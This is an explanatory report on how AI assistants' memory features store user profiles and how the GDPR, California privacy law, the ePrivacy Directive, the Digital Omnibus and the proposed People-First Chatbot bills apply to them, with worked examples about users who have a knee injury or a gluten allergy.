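# Consumer protection and transparency rules for AI assistants that remember users

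## How assistants remember users, and which laws apply

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and Meta AI answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. The first versions started every conversation with no information from earlier ones. Since 2024, providers have added memory, which keeps information from one conversation for use in later ones, so a user who mentions being vegetarian gets meatless recipes months later. Companion apps such as Replika, which people use for friendship or romance, rely on memory to keep a relationship going. Everything held in memory about a user forms a stored profile, which includes facts the user stated and inferences, meaning conclusions the system drew that the user did not state.

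Legislators wrote much of the law that applies to these profiles with other things in mind. The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016, six years before ChatGPT appeared, and the Federal Trade Commission Act, the main American statute against deceptive business practices, dates from 1914. How well these laws fit depends partly on where and in what form information about a user is stored.

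### Weights, context and stored data

A language model, the part of an assistant that produces text, consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Its maker sets the weights during training, and a user's chat normally doesn't change them. All users share the same weights, but the context differs from user to user. The context is the text that the application sends to the model for a single answer. It contains the company's instructions, the conversation so far and the new message. When memory is on, the application also adds some text about the user from a database. The model retains none of this after it replies, so the application has to send the text again next time.

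Suppose Dana asks an assistant in March what to pack for a hospital stay and mentions a knee operation. The application stores a one-line memory entry, "Recovering from knee surgery". In June, Dana opens a new conversation and asks for a weekend plan in Snowdonia. The model receives the company's instructions, then the memory entry under a heading such as "Known about this user", then the request. It proposes the mountain railway and a level path round a lake, rather than the walk up the mountain it would probably have suggested without the entry. The reply need not mention the knee, so if the knee has healed by then, Dana could get a worse plan without knowing why.

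This design is useful for legal purposes because the line about the knee is ordinary data in a database under Dana's account, where the company can find, display, correct or erase it. A model's weights can't be searched or edited this way, since no single number in them represents Dana's knee. Chats can still affect the weights more slowly, through training. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use both chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models, unless the user turns that off. This training affects later models that serve all users, and its setting is separate from the one for memory.

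### Saved entries, past chats and background summaries

The simplest store is a list of individual entries like Dana's. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives "Remember that I don't own a car" as an example of what a user might ask Gemini to save. ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, was also a list. In *Dreaming*, the 2026 announcement of a replacement, OpenAI conceded that ChatGPT had needed a strong cue, such as an explicit instruction, before it saved anything, and that the entries went stale.

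An application can also remember users without a list, by searching old conversations for passages relevant to the new request and copying them into the context. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, each search appears on screen as a separate step, and only paying customers have the feature. Because the information is stored in the old chats themselves, there may be no separate note about the user to inspect.

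Background summaries are the furthest removed from what the user typed. A separate process reads many conversations and writes a description of the user without being asked to remember anything. It might write "Has limited mobility" based on Dana's packing question, two cancelled gym sessions and a question about hotel lifts, though Dana never said so. OpenAI calls its version "dreaming" and introduced the first one in April 2025 to supplement the saved list. In the 2026 system, dreaming is the foundation of ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI released this system first to paying users in the United States and planned to extend it to other countries and free accounts within weeks, having cut the computing needed to serve free users to about a fifth.

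OpenAI's demonstrations illustrate the commercial case for memory. In one, a user who has been to Singapore asks which takeaway restaurants are still open. Using an outdated note about the trip, the assistant lists all-night restaurants in Singapore. The new system revises notes about coming trips once they are over, so it lists places near the user's home in California. OpenAI reports improvements on its own tests of recalling useful facts, respecting preferences and keeping up with the passage of time. These tests measure whether an answer uses stored information correctly, but OpenAI reports no test of whether the user would have wanted it used.

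Anthropic has made the opposite change. Claude's older memory, which a few organisations still have, was a summary rewritten every 24 hours. Anthropic describes the current version as a set of separate topics that the application saves during the chat. Two leading companies have therefore roughly swapped designs within about a year, and a rule written for either design would fit the other badly.

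### What the products keep and what users can change

Memory is often on by default. Anthropic turns it on for all personal plans, free or paid. Google did the same with Gemini's Memory setting in Britain, according to its announcement *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*. OpenAI explains on its help page what happens when memory is on, but not whether it is on by default. Microsoft describes Copilot as remembering key details "if personalization is enabled", which also doesn't specify the default.

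The companies differ more on sensitive subjects. By default, Anthropic keeps health, race, religion, politics and gender identity out of Claude's memory. Users can include them by turning on a further setting, and the application then shows a notice whenever it saves something of that kind. A few things stay out even on request, including immigration status and criminal history. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Gemini may use sensitive information from a user's chats to personalise answers when Memory is on. OpenAI warns that sensitive information can appear in ChatGPT's memory if the user shares it. So with memory on, Dana's knee operation could enter the profile in ChatGPT or Gemini without any further decision by Dana, but Claude could save it only if Dana had turned on the further setting.

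Assistants can also use information from outside their chats. ChatGPT's memory can draw on uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the plan and region. Gemini can draw on Gmail, Google Photos, search history and YouTube if users opt in to connecting them. Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025) suggests that its assistant began with details people shared in one-to-one chats on WhatsApp and Messenger. But Meta also personalises the assistant's answers using a person's age, gender and interests, and it infers those interests from activity across its products, including the advertisements the person looks at. It also shares remembered details between accounts that someone has linked in its Accounts Center. A person who tells Meta AI very little may therefore still get answers based on a lot of information about them.

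The help pages of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta set out these main controls:

| Assistant | What memory takes from chats | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Saved entries and a background summary | Read and correct the summary; delete entries; turn memory off; open a temporary chat that creates no memories |
| Gemini | Saved instructions and "personalised insights" from past chats | Read, edit and delete parts of a summary, where available; turn Memory off; open a temporary chat |
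| Claude | Topics saved during the chat | Read, edit or delete each topic; pause or erase all memory; turn memory off for one chat |
| Copilot | Key details and preferences, such as goals and recurring tasks | Delete one saved memory or all of them; disable personalisation and memory |
| Meta AI | Details from direct chats with the assistant | Tell the assistant to remember a detail; delete remembered details |

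Some of these controls do less than their names suggest. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option reduces later references to a subject but does not delete the underlying chat, file or email. Turning memory off does not delete past chats either, and ChatGPT may build new memories from them if the user turns it on again. OpenAI also reserves the right to make limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations, whatever the memory setting.

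The visible memory, meaning what a settings page shows, can be smaller than the stored profile. OpenAI calls ChatGPT's summary "a high-level view" that may leave out details because they are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or from sources that the page does not display individually. Anthropic promises that users can see exactly what Claude remembers, listed by topic, but that promise covers only the topics. Claude's answers can still include information that no topic contains, found by searching past chats.

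Google added its summary page for Gemini only in November 2026. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, describes a page that sorts details under headings such as relationships, work and interests and keeps a history of changes. Google officially limits it to adults in the United States with a paid plan, though Keverenge found it working on a free account outside the country. Before that, the main way for users to check what Gemini remembered was to ask it in a chat, and Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, found the replies inconsistent and sometimes incomplete. The new page is clearly better, but establishing how complete it is would take an outside audit.

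### What happens when a user deletes a chat

Deleting a conversation may not make an assistant forget what the user said in it. In ChatGPT, a separate saved memory can remain, and OpenAI tells users to delete that memory, the chat where they first mentioned the subject, and any other copy in files or connected apps. OpenAI may then keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days. In Claude, deleting a conversation does not remove the memory entries that came from it, so the user has to find and delete them individually. Microsoft says the same of saved memories in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its workplace product.

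Google, by contrast, tells users to delete a past chat if they want to stop Gemini from using information in it for personalisation. If the same information is also in a connected app, Google says that the user must disconnect the app as well, and deleting an email or a photo in the app itself may take days to affect Gemini. If human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, detached from the user's account.

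The effect of deletion can change when a company redesigns its product. In August 2026, the same help page for Claude still described both generations of memory. Under the older one, Anthropic removed a deleted conversation from the memory summary within 24 hours. Under the newer one, memory entries stay after the user deletes the conversation. A user who had learned the old behaviour would wrongly expect deleting a chat to remove it from memory too.

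The standard that matters to such a user is functional deletion, meaning that nobody can retrieve the information and it no longer affects the assistant's answers. Ellis tested this with Gemini. She had told it in Afrikaans that she had two cats, and the fact turned up in English in her summary. After she typed an instruction to remove it, Gemini could no longer answer how many cats she had, but it still retained the information that she had made a change to her summary concerning cats. This is harmless with cats, but a note that someone has removed a detail about a pregnancy would reveal most of what the deletion was meant to hide. One reporter's trial cannot show how often this happens, but it does show that deleting a fact does not necessarily remove all trace of its subject.

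### The three bodies of law

The EU's main data protection law, the GDPR, applies to any information relating to an identifiable person and puts duties on whoever decides why and how to use it. An organisation needs a legal ground for holding the data, and the person has rights over it, including access and correction. Health data, such as the line about Dana's knee, get extra protection. In the United States, state statutes such as the California Consumer Privacy Act provide some similar protections. Memory features already raise questions about the legal ground. Google names consent as its ground for Gemini's Memory under EU and UK law, but it launched the setting in Britain switched on, and under the GDPR, consent should be a clear, affirmative act.

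Consumer law governs unfair dealing by traders. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading and aggressive practices towards consumers, and the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive ones. Both apply whether or not the trader has handled personal data properly. If a company falsely told Dana that deleting a chat erased everything, the violation would be the false statement itself. Consumer law would also apply if the assistant steered Dana towards an expensive knee brace and hid that the manufacturer had paid for the recommendation.

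AI rules apply based on what a system is and how it behaves, so they can cover an assistant that stores nothing about Dana. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans certain manipulative techniques that cause significant harm and requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Several American states have passed narrower laws on companion chatbots, which they define broadly as chatbots able to meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. California's law, for example, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide.

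These laws overlap, and people who favour regulation disagree about which to rely on most. They also disagree, both with each other and with people who want no new rules, about two policy questions. The first is whether users should be able to inspect and correct their profile, and if so, whether that means the summary on a settings page or everything that can alter an answer, including inferences. The second is whether the rules should cover only privacy or also behavioural effects, which are changes in what a user believes, feels, buys or does because of how the assistant acts. A good answer to the first question would not settle the second, because a company could hold accurate information about Dana, with Dana's consent and where Dana can see it, and still use it to flatter Dana or to sell things.

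## The case that data protection law already covers the profile

The simplest position on memory is that Europe needs no new right. The GDPR already lets people see, correct and erase what a company holds about them, including a stored profile. Loomba and Leong (2026), lawyers at the American firm ZwillGen, come close to this view in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*. They describe what an application saves about a user as searchable storage that may carry the same duties as any customer database.

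They also supply a good test case. Suppose a user named Nora, who is allergic to gluten, asks an assistant where to buy a cake for a friend who loves sponge. The memory system wrongly concludes that Nora can eat gluten and replaces the entry "Allergic to gluten" with "Eats gluten". The next time she wants a restaurant, the assistant suggests one known for its fresh pasta. The example tests whether the GDPR can handle an ordinary mistake that involves no deception or data leak.

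### The cake under the GDPR

"Eats gluten" is stored under Nora's account and is about her, so it is personal data under Article 4(1) of the GDPR even though it is false. If the application also saves "Nora's friend Tom loves sponge cake", that can be Tom's personal data, even if he has never used the product. The GDPR exempts people managing their own household affairs, so Nora has no duties to Tom under it, but the exemption does not cover the company.

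Article 4(4) of the GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as health, interests or behaviour. A list of entries that Nora dictates probably falls outside this definition, but a background process that infers her diet from her chats is profiling. The blog post *The Compliance Trap in ChatGPT Dreaming V3* says there is almost no room to argue that ChatGPT's summaries are not profiling. Profiling is lawful if it meets the regulation's other rules.

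One of those is accuracy. Under Article 5(1)(d), the company must take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase, without delay, data that is inaccurate given the purpose it serves. This duty applies whether or not Nora complains. What counts as reasonable presumably depends on how much harm a mistake could do, so the company might have to ask Nora before overwriting an allergy but not before changing her favourite cuisine.

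The company also needs a legal ground under Article 6, and the realistic ones are consent, necessity for a contract and legitimate interests. The contract ground looks weak because in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, 2023) the EU Court of Justice limited it to processing that is objectively indispensable to the service, and doubted that personalised content on a social network met that standard. A company that offers temporary chats without memory has largely conceded that its assistant works without it. The remaining grounds are consent, which Nora could withdraw at any time, and legitimate interests, which would require the company to weigh its interests against hers.

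Health data is special category data, which Article 9 prohibits companies from processing unless an exception applies. For a consumer assistant, the obvious exception is explicit consent. When Nora types "I'm allergic to gluten", she shows that she wants the assistant to take account of the allergy in that conversation, but it is a stretch to read this as explicit consent to keep the fact for years. Claude's separate setting for sensitive subjects comes closer to what Article 9 requires than the general memory switch in ChatGPT or Gemini.

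The Court of Justice has read Article 9 broadly enough to cover data that only implies something sensitive. *OT* (C-184/20), decided in 2022, concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests, which an ethics commission then published online. The Court held that the name of a spouse or partner could count as data on sexual orientation, because a reader could deduce the orientation from it. On that reading, "Buys gluten-free flour" is health data too, and so, probably, is "Eats gluten" when it replaces a recorded allergy. This may be more protection than providers can deliver, because almost any long chat history allows someone to deduce something about health, religion or sex life. A strict reading of *OT* would therefore require explicit consent for nearly every background summary.

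When the company collects Nora's data, Article 13 requires it to tell her why it wants the data, what legal ground it relies on, how long it will keep the data and what rights she has. The company would need to explain that the application draws conclusions from her chats and uses them in later answers. A promise to "improve your experience" would not be enough. The conclusions themselves arguably come under Article 14, which covers data that a company did not obtain from the person and adds a duty to disclose the source.

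Article 15 is the most useful provision for Nora because it covers more than the visible memory. She can demand a copy of all her personal data, normally within a month. That would include the gluten entry, the background summary, the old chats that the application searches and any advertising interests linked to her account. The Court of Justice held in 2023, in *FF* (C-487/21), that the copy must be a faithful and intelligible reproduction. So if a company converts chats into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that help software find related passages, it could not send Nora only the numbers. She is also entitled to any available information about the source of data that she did not provide herself. *The Compliance Trap* describes how ChatGPT kept suggesting vegan restaurants after the writer experimented with a plant-based diet. The writer could not find out which conversation was responsible,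 and could have used that right.

Article 16 then gives Nora a right to rectification, meaning that the company must correct the entry without undue delay. Under Article 17 she can have it erased instead, for instance because she has withdrawn her consent. Article 18 lets her insist that the company stop using a disputed entry while it checks. For someone with an allergy, that may be worth more than a correction a month later. (A further right, to take data to a rival service, has more to do with competition.)

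If the company relies on legitimate interests, Article 21 lets Nora object to the profiling on grounds relating to her situation. The company must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons that override her interests. If it uses the profile for direct marketing, it must stop whenever she objects.

Article 22 probably does not help Nora. It restricts decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, describes a case that meets this test. Uber deactivated four drivers' accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud, and for three of them the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. A restaurant suggestion is hardly such a decision, even if following it could put her in hospital. An assistant that orders her groceries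 without asking would be harder to classify.

Finally, Article 25 requires the company to design its product to meet these duties and, by default, to process only the data that each purpose needs. For memory, sensible measures would include storing the source of each entry, treating allergies differently from tastes, and separating facts about the user from facts about people the user mentions. That separation would have prevented the mistake about the cake. Scanning every chat by default for anything that might prove useful is hard to reconcile with Article 25.

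*The Compliance Trap* goes further and concludes that automatic memory cannot fully comply with any serious privacy law, because its makers designed it to work without consent. This seems too strong, since a company could ask for consent when a user first opens the app, run the background process afterwards and show where each entry came from. These changes would not settle what the company must do when a user disputes one of its conclusions about them.

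### What it means to correct an inference

When Nora asks for a correction, the company could reply that the entry accurately records what its system concluded, so there is nothing to correct. This argument has some support in the case law.

In *YS* (C-141/12), decided in 2014, applicants for Dutch residence permits asked to see an internal document in which an official analysed their cases. The Court of Justice held that the facts about the applicants in the document were personal data but the legal analysis was not. The right of access exists partly so that people can check data about themselves and have errors corrected, and the Court did not think applicants could do this with a legal analysis. If an inference counts as this kind of analysis, Nora has no right to see or correct it.

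The Court was more generous in *Nowak* (C-434/16), in 2017. Nowak, a trainee accountant who had failed an exam, wanted his script. The Court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data, because the term covers opinions and assessments as well as facts, provided that they relate to the person by their content, purpose or effect. That brings most inferences within the law. But a candidate cannot use the right of rectification to correct wrong answers after the exam, and would have to challenge the examiner's judgment through an appeal. The Court's examples of inaccuracy were more clerical, such as comments that fail to record the examiner's actual evaluation.

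In *Nowak*, the Court held that the accuracy of data depends on its purpose. An exam script exists to show what a candidate knew on the day, so a wrong answer is accurate data about that. A memory entry exists to help the assistant give Nora suitable answers, and "Eats gluten" fails at this however faithfully the company recorded it. Nora would lose if a court applied *Nowak* mechanically and looked only at whether the database faithfully records the system's evaluation. *YS* is also easy to distinguish, because Nora is better placed than anyone to check whether she can eat gluten, and she has no appeal against a restaurant suggestion. A court would very probably side with her.

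Other entries are much harder to correct. Suppose that after Nora asks forty questions about stomach pain, the system writes "Tends to worry too much about symptoms", and the assistant's answers become more soothing. Nora disagrees with the entry, but no test can settle who is right. Article 16 lets people complete their data with a supplementary statement, which makes sense for a paper file where an official reads both sides. In an assistant, the statement would be one more piece of text for the model, and nobody can say in advance whether "The user disputes being a worrier" would lead the model to treat her next symptom more seriously or less.

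Wachter and Mittelstadt made the general version of this criticism in 2019, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*. They argued that the Court's rulings give people control over the data that goes into an assessment but little protection against a bad assessment, which is often what hurts them. They proposed a new right covering "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that damage privacy or reputation, or that are hard to verify but feed into important decisions. Before using such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data is an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is acceptable and relevant for the purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. The person could then challenge an unreasonable inference.

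Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal would probably cover the entry about worrying, which is intrusive, but perhaps not the one about gluten. Defenders of the present law can reasonably reply that Nora doesn't need to prove she isn't a worrier, because she can withdraw consent or object and have the entry erased. Wachter and Mittelstadt's criticism is strongest when a lender or an insurer wants to keep an inference that counts against someone. An assistant's provider has little reason to keep a description that its own customer rejects, and it would struggle to show compelling grounds for doing so. But this reply only works if Nora finds the entry. Under the proposed right, the company would have to justify the inference before using it, even if she never looked. Articles 5 and 25 give some support to such a duty, but they don't set out anything as specific as a three-part justification.

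Nora may at least be entitled to learn how the system reached its conclusion. The leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data. A complex formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims that the details are trade secrets, it must give them to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

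For Nora, such an explanation might be that if she had not asked about a sponge cake, the entry would still read "Allergic to gluten". The company could check this by running the process again without the cake chat. However, the Court was interpreting a part of Article 15 about automated decisions covered by Article 22, and Nora's restaurant suggestion probably isn't one. She may have only the right to know the source of the data.

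A correction also has to last. The cake chat is still in Nora's history, and a process that rereads it could repeat the mistake. To prevent this, the company might store a note that overrides the chat, such as "Allergic to gluten; the sponge cake was for a friend". The note is health data, so storing it requires Nora's explicit consent. If she wants the error removed but doesn't want her allergy on file, the company would have to erase the entry and exclude the chat from future summaries. A right to correct an inference can therefore lead a company to hold more sensitive data about someone.

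### Saved entries and facts in model weights

Nora's entry is a line in a database that someone can find and change, but a false statement that a model produces from its weights is much harder to deal with. In one complaint, the Austrian campaign group noyb objected that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure and that OpenAI would not provide information about the content of its models. *The right of access to large language models* (2024), a guide to access requests by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, says that even a copy of the weights would have been useless to the complainant, since countless weights contribute to any one statement.

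Regulators have drawn different conclusions from this. The Hamburg authority, following the Danish one, concluded that language models contain no personal data, so people have no right of access or rectification against the model itself. VISCHER considers that wrong. The French regulator accepted that companies could not yet identify the weights relating to a particular person, but thought research might change this. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, called for assessing case by case whether a model is anonymous.

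This uncertainty does not extend to the logs and databases around a model. VISCHER treats logs of user inputs and system answers as subject to access requests in the usual way.

A ChatGPT user can correct the memory summary in the settings, but someone who wants ChatGPT to stop repeating a false claim from the public internet has to follow the process in OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*. They must submit proof of identity, links to the chats in question and detailed reasons. OpenAI then weighs the request against freedom of expression and the public interest, and warns that it cannot independently investigate disputed facts. Even a successful request only keeps the information out of ChatGPT's answers.

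Memory can lose this advantage if the provider also trains models on users' chats, since correcting Nora's entry would not change a model already trained on the cake conversation. The risk to her is probably small, because training adjusts weights rather than copying text into them, and VISCHER expects models to retain mainly facts that appear often in the training data, such as a famous politician's birthday.

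### Memory on the user's own device

Some assistants keep their memory on the user's phone or computer. OpenClaw, an agent that can send emails and manage a calendar, writes what it remembers to disk, and some new smartphones have a built-in agent that remembers instructions by default. In *Memory as cookies?*, Zhang and Zhu (2026) argue that the EU's ePrivacy Directive of 2002, the source of Europe's cookie banners, already covers this kind of memory. Article 5(3) of the directive requires consent before anyone stores information on a user's device or reads information already there, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user explicitly requested.

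Zhang and Zhu find that local memory meets all the conditions. Saved conversations and preferences are "information", a phone or laptop is "terminal equipment", and memory consists of storing information and reading it later. They add that memory serves much the same purposes as cookies, such as recognising a returning user and analysing behaviour over time. The European Data Protection Board and the UK regulator have both confirmed that the rule extends beyond cookies.

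If the argument is right, companies would need consent for some memory that they might otherwise justify under the GDPR by legitimate interests. Much would depend on the exception for storage that is necessary for something the user requested. It surely covers saving a note about Nora's allergy when she tells her phone to remember it. It probably doesn't cover the phone's inference from the cake chat that she eats gluten, because she had only asked for a cake shop. The directive would then treat instructions differently from background inferences, which seems sensible. It is less clear how well the rule suits software that keeps notes on Nora's own computer and never sends them to its maker.

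Zhang and Zhu have mixed feelings about the result. They cite Santos and colleagues, who counted 22 legal requirements for a valid cookie banner and found most of them impossible to assess properly, and they expect memory to make the system even more complicated. Their main worry is that making on-device memory more burdensome could lead companies to store memory on their own servers, which is often worse for privacy. This is a serious objection to relying on the cookie rule, because most of its extra protection would go to the users who need it least.

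### California's rights over inferences

The California Consumer Privacy Act gives residents the right to know what a business holds about them, to have it deleted and, since 2023, to have it corrected. It is clearer than the GDPR on inferences. As Loomba and Leong point out, its definition of personal information expressly includes inferences that a business uses to profile a consumer. In 2022 the state's attorney general issued an opinion that the right to know covers inferences a business generates internally, although the business does not have to reveal the algorithm behind them. If Nora lived in California, she would not have to argue about *YS* and *Nowak* to see the entry "Eats gluten".

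The other two rights are weaker. A business must make "commercially reasonable efforts" to correct inaccurate information, but it may consider all the circumstances and ask for documents before deciding. If it refuses to correct health information, the consumer can add a statement of up to 250 words about each disputed item. The right to delete covers information that the business collected *from* the consumer. An inference is arguably something the business made itself, so if Nora deleted the cake chat, the company might still be able to lawfully keep the conclusion it drew from it.

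Unlike European law, California law generally doesn't require a business to have a legal ground for keeping a profile or explicit consent to record an adult's allergy, though Nora could tell the business to limit some uses of sensitive information. The case for relying on existing law is therefore stronger in Europe on collection and deletion, but simpler in California on access to inferences. California has also taken a clearer position on models. A 2024 amendment specifies that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it, which is nearly the opposite of the Hamburg authority's view.

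### The decision against Replika's maker

An Italian case is the best evidence that existing law can apply to a chatbot with memory. In February 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection regulator, ordered Luka, the American maker of Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. In April 2025 it fined the company €5 million. It found that Luka had not properly identified a legal ground for its processing, that its privacy notice was inadequate, and that it had no way of checking users' ages, though it claimed to exclude minors. These failures breached general GDPR duties, including Articles 5, 6, 13 and 25, so Italy did not need a special law on companion apps.

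The case is less encouraging about the speed and depth of enforcement. The fine came more than two years after the order. The violations were basic, so the Garante did not have to decide whether something Replika had inferred about a user was accurate, or what correcting it would involve. Luka had no establishment in the EU, so the Garante could act alone. Most large AI companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish regulator normally leads cases against them.

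Guidance from regulators would help with questions like Nora's. In February 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, adopted a joint opinion on a proposal to amend the GDPR, not on how to apply the law to memory.

### The Digital Omnibus

That proposal is the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR, the cookie rules and other digital laws that the European Commission published in November 2025. The Commission presents it as simplification and estimates that it would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament must both approve it before it becomes law. The Council settled its position on October 21, 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*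 (Rudl, 2026), Parliament should have its position in February, after which the two can negotiate. noyb's *Ranking* (2026) covers more than 1,000 amendments from members of Parliament on the privacy rules alone, so the final text is hard to predict.

The change that matters most here would give companies broader grounds to resist an access request, for example because the person wants the data for a purpose other than data protection. Turki reports on a study of the Commission's text for the European Trade Union Institute. In it, Ponce Del Castillo and le Bonniec applied the proposed rules to four workplace cases that had ended in enforcement or successful claims. In one case, Uber drivers had used access requests to learn how the company's systems treated them, and in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to disclose specified data. The study concluded that similar results would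 be harder to obtain under the new rules. The institute speaks for workers and the exercise is hypothetical, but the same problem would arise with assistants. If Nora ate the pasta, fell ill and requested her profile as evidence, the company could object that she wanted it for a lawsuit.

The Council also seems to want some change here. Its position includes simpler handling of "unfounded or excessive" requests, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). How much the rules change matters a great deal for memory, because Article 15 is the only one of Nora's rights that lets her see more than the settings page shows, and she can't correct an entry she doesn't know about.

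The Council has resisted the Commission on some other points. It would keep the present definition of personal data, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The Commission had also wanted to loosen Article 22, on automated decisions, though few answers from an assistant would come under it. The campaign network EDRi (2026) objected that the change would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even where a person could have made it. An early Council draft appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

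The Council would also keep the cookie rule in the ePrivacy Directive and add exceptions to its consent requirement, including one for storage necessary to provide a service. Zhang and Zhu had suggested fitting local memory into an exception in Article 88a, which the Commission's version would have added to the GDPR. The Council deleted that article, but its own exception for services might have a similar effect.

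A new article on AI could change the legal basis for memory. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls it a "digital expropriation" under which companies could automatically claim a legitimate interest in using personal data for AI. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a June draft since replaced by the October position, had milder wording. It let companies rely on legitimate interests "where appropriate", unless the person's own interests and rights outweighed theirs. noyb argues that the safeguards in the October text only repeat duties that would apply anyway. If the article covers the use of AI as well as training, a provider could run memory without asking for consent at less legal risk, and Nora would have to object afterwards.

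Nora's allergy might keep its stronger protection. The June draft created an exception for sensitive data that remains in an AI system by accident, for example because a developer failed to filter it out of the training data. A recital, which is a passage explaining how to read the law, excluded from this exception any sensitive data that people give to a system while using it. If that exclusion survives the negotiations, companies will still need Nora's explicit consent to remember that she can't eat gluten.

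## The case for rules written for chatbot memory

The GDPR gives Nora general rights, and several depend on how a court would apply words such as "accurate" and "necessary" to a note about her diet. Some campaigners and researchers want legislators to write rules specifically for chatbots, saying what a company may remember, for how long, and what it must show the user. Their case is stronger in the United States, where many people have no such general rights. Only 23 states have a comprehensive privacy law, according to *U.S. Legislation*, a page from the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that tracks privacy bills. Even newer rights can be limited to major decisions. According to the law firm Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026), Vermont lets consumers question the result of profiling, and review and correct the data behind it, when it leads to a decision with legal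 or similarly significant effects, such as one about housing. Like Article 22 of the GDPR, this would probably not cover a restaurant suggestion.

In its policy brief *AI Agents and Memory*, the Washington think tank New America makes a broader argument about agents, meaning assistants that carry out tasks across several services. In one example, a user asks an assistant to find a physical therapist. When the user later applies for disability accommodations, the assistant brings up the earlier request unprompted to recommend insurance cover. The GDPR requires a company to specify its purposes in advance, but an agent combines information as each task comes up. Consent also means less, because one instruction can set off actions at dozens of services that the user never sees. New America still treats existing privacy law as the starting point. Its argument is most convincing for agents connected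 to many services, since a list of food preferences in a single chat app is much less of a problem under the GDPR.

### The People-First Chatbot Bill

Three American advocacy groups have turned this view into a model bill, a draft that any legislature can adapt. They are the Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and Fairplay, which campaigns on children's safety online. Their staff members Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026) published a first version, *People-First Chatbot Bill*, in January, and Winters and colleagues revised it in June. On July 9, Representatives Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Greg Casar of Texas introduced a federal version, the *People-First Chatbot Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). EPIC (2026) presents the groups' model as the basis for it.

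The federal text is still a bill. The official U.S. House record lists it as H.R. 9619, and Policy Soup's *H.R. 9619 (119th) Legislative Design* shows that it was referred to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. In August, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed three chatbot bills in Congress that had passed a committee or a chamber, and H.R. 9619 was not among them. If both chambers don't pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

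The three versions differ on points that matter a good deal for memory:

| | Model bill, January | Model bill, June | Federal text, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users can obtain | Chat logs | Chat logs and personal data, including inferences | Chat logs |
| What users can have deleted | No right | No right | Chat logs and personal data |
| What users can have corrected | No right | No right | No right |
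| Which profiling it limits | Personality and behaviour | Emotional characteristics and vulnerabilities | Emotional vulnerability and distinct behaviour |
| Longest retention of chat logs | 10 years | 5 years | 5 years |

All three would also ban the use of chat logs for advertising and make companies liable for injuries that their chatbots cause.

### What the limits would mean for a stored profile

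One clause, identical in all three versions, could change chatbot memory more than any other. It prohibits a company from using personal data "other than input data" to inform answers unless the user has affirmatively consented and the use is necessary for something the user expressly requested. Input data is what the user gave the chatbot, such as text, a photo or a file. Personal data includes inferences. Read literally, the clause would let an assistant search Nora's old chats without asking her. To use "Eats gluten", which she never typed, the assistant would need her consent and a request that made the information necessary. Background summaries would then need an opt-in.

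The drafters may not have intended this. Their January list of highlights describes the clause as a restriction on personal data "from outside of chatbot interactions", which suggests they were thinking of practices like Meta's use of activity on its other products. A company would argue that a conclusion drawn from Nora's own chats does not come from outside them. The definitions favour the stricter reading, but a bill aimed at chatbots should not leave such an important question open.

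The People-First texts cover a narrower range of profiling than the GDPR's concept does, but their limits are stricter within that range. A company could use the profiling they cover only for what an express request requires, with no exception for general consent. The entry "Tends to worry too much about symptoms" would probably fall under all three versions. "Eats gluten" would fall outside the June version, which covers only emotional characteristics, and it is debatable whether diet is a "distinct" behavioural characteristic under the federal version.

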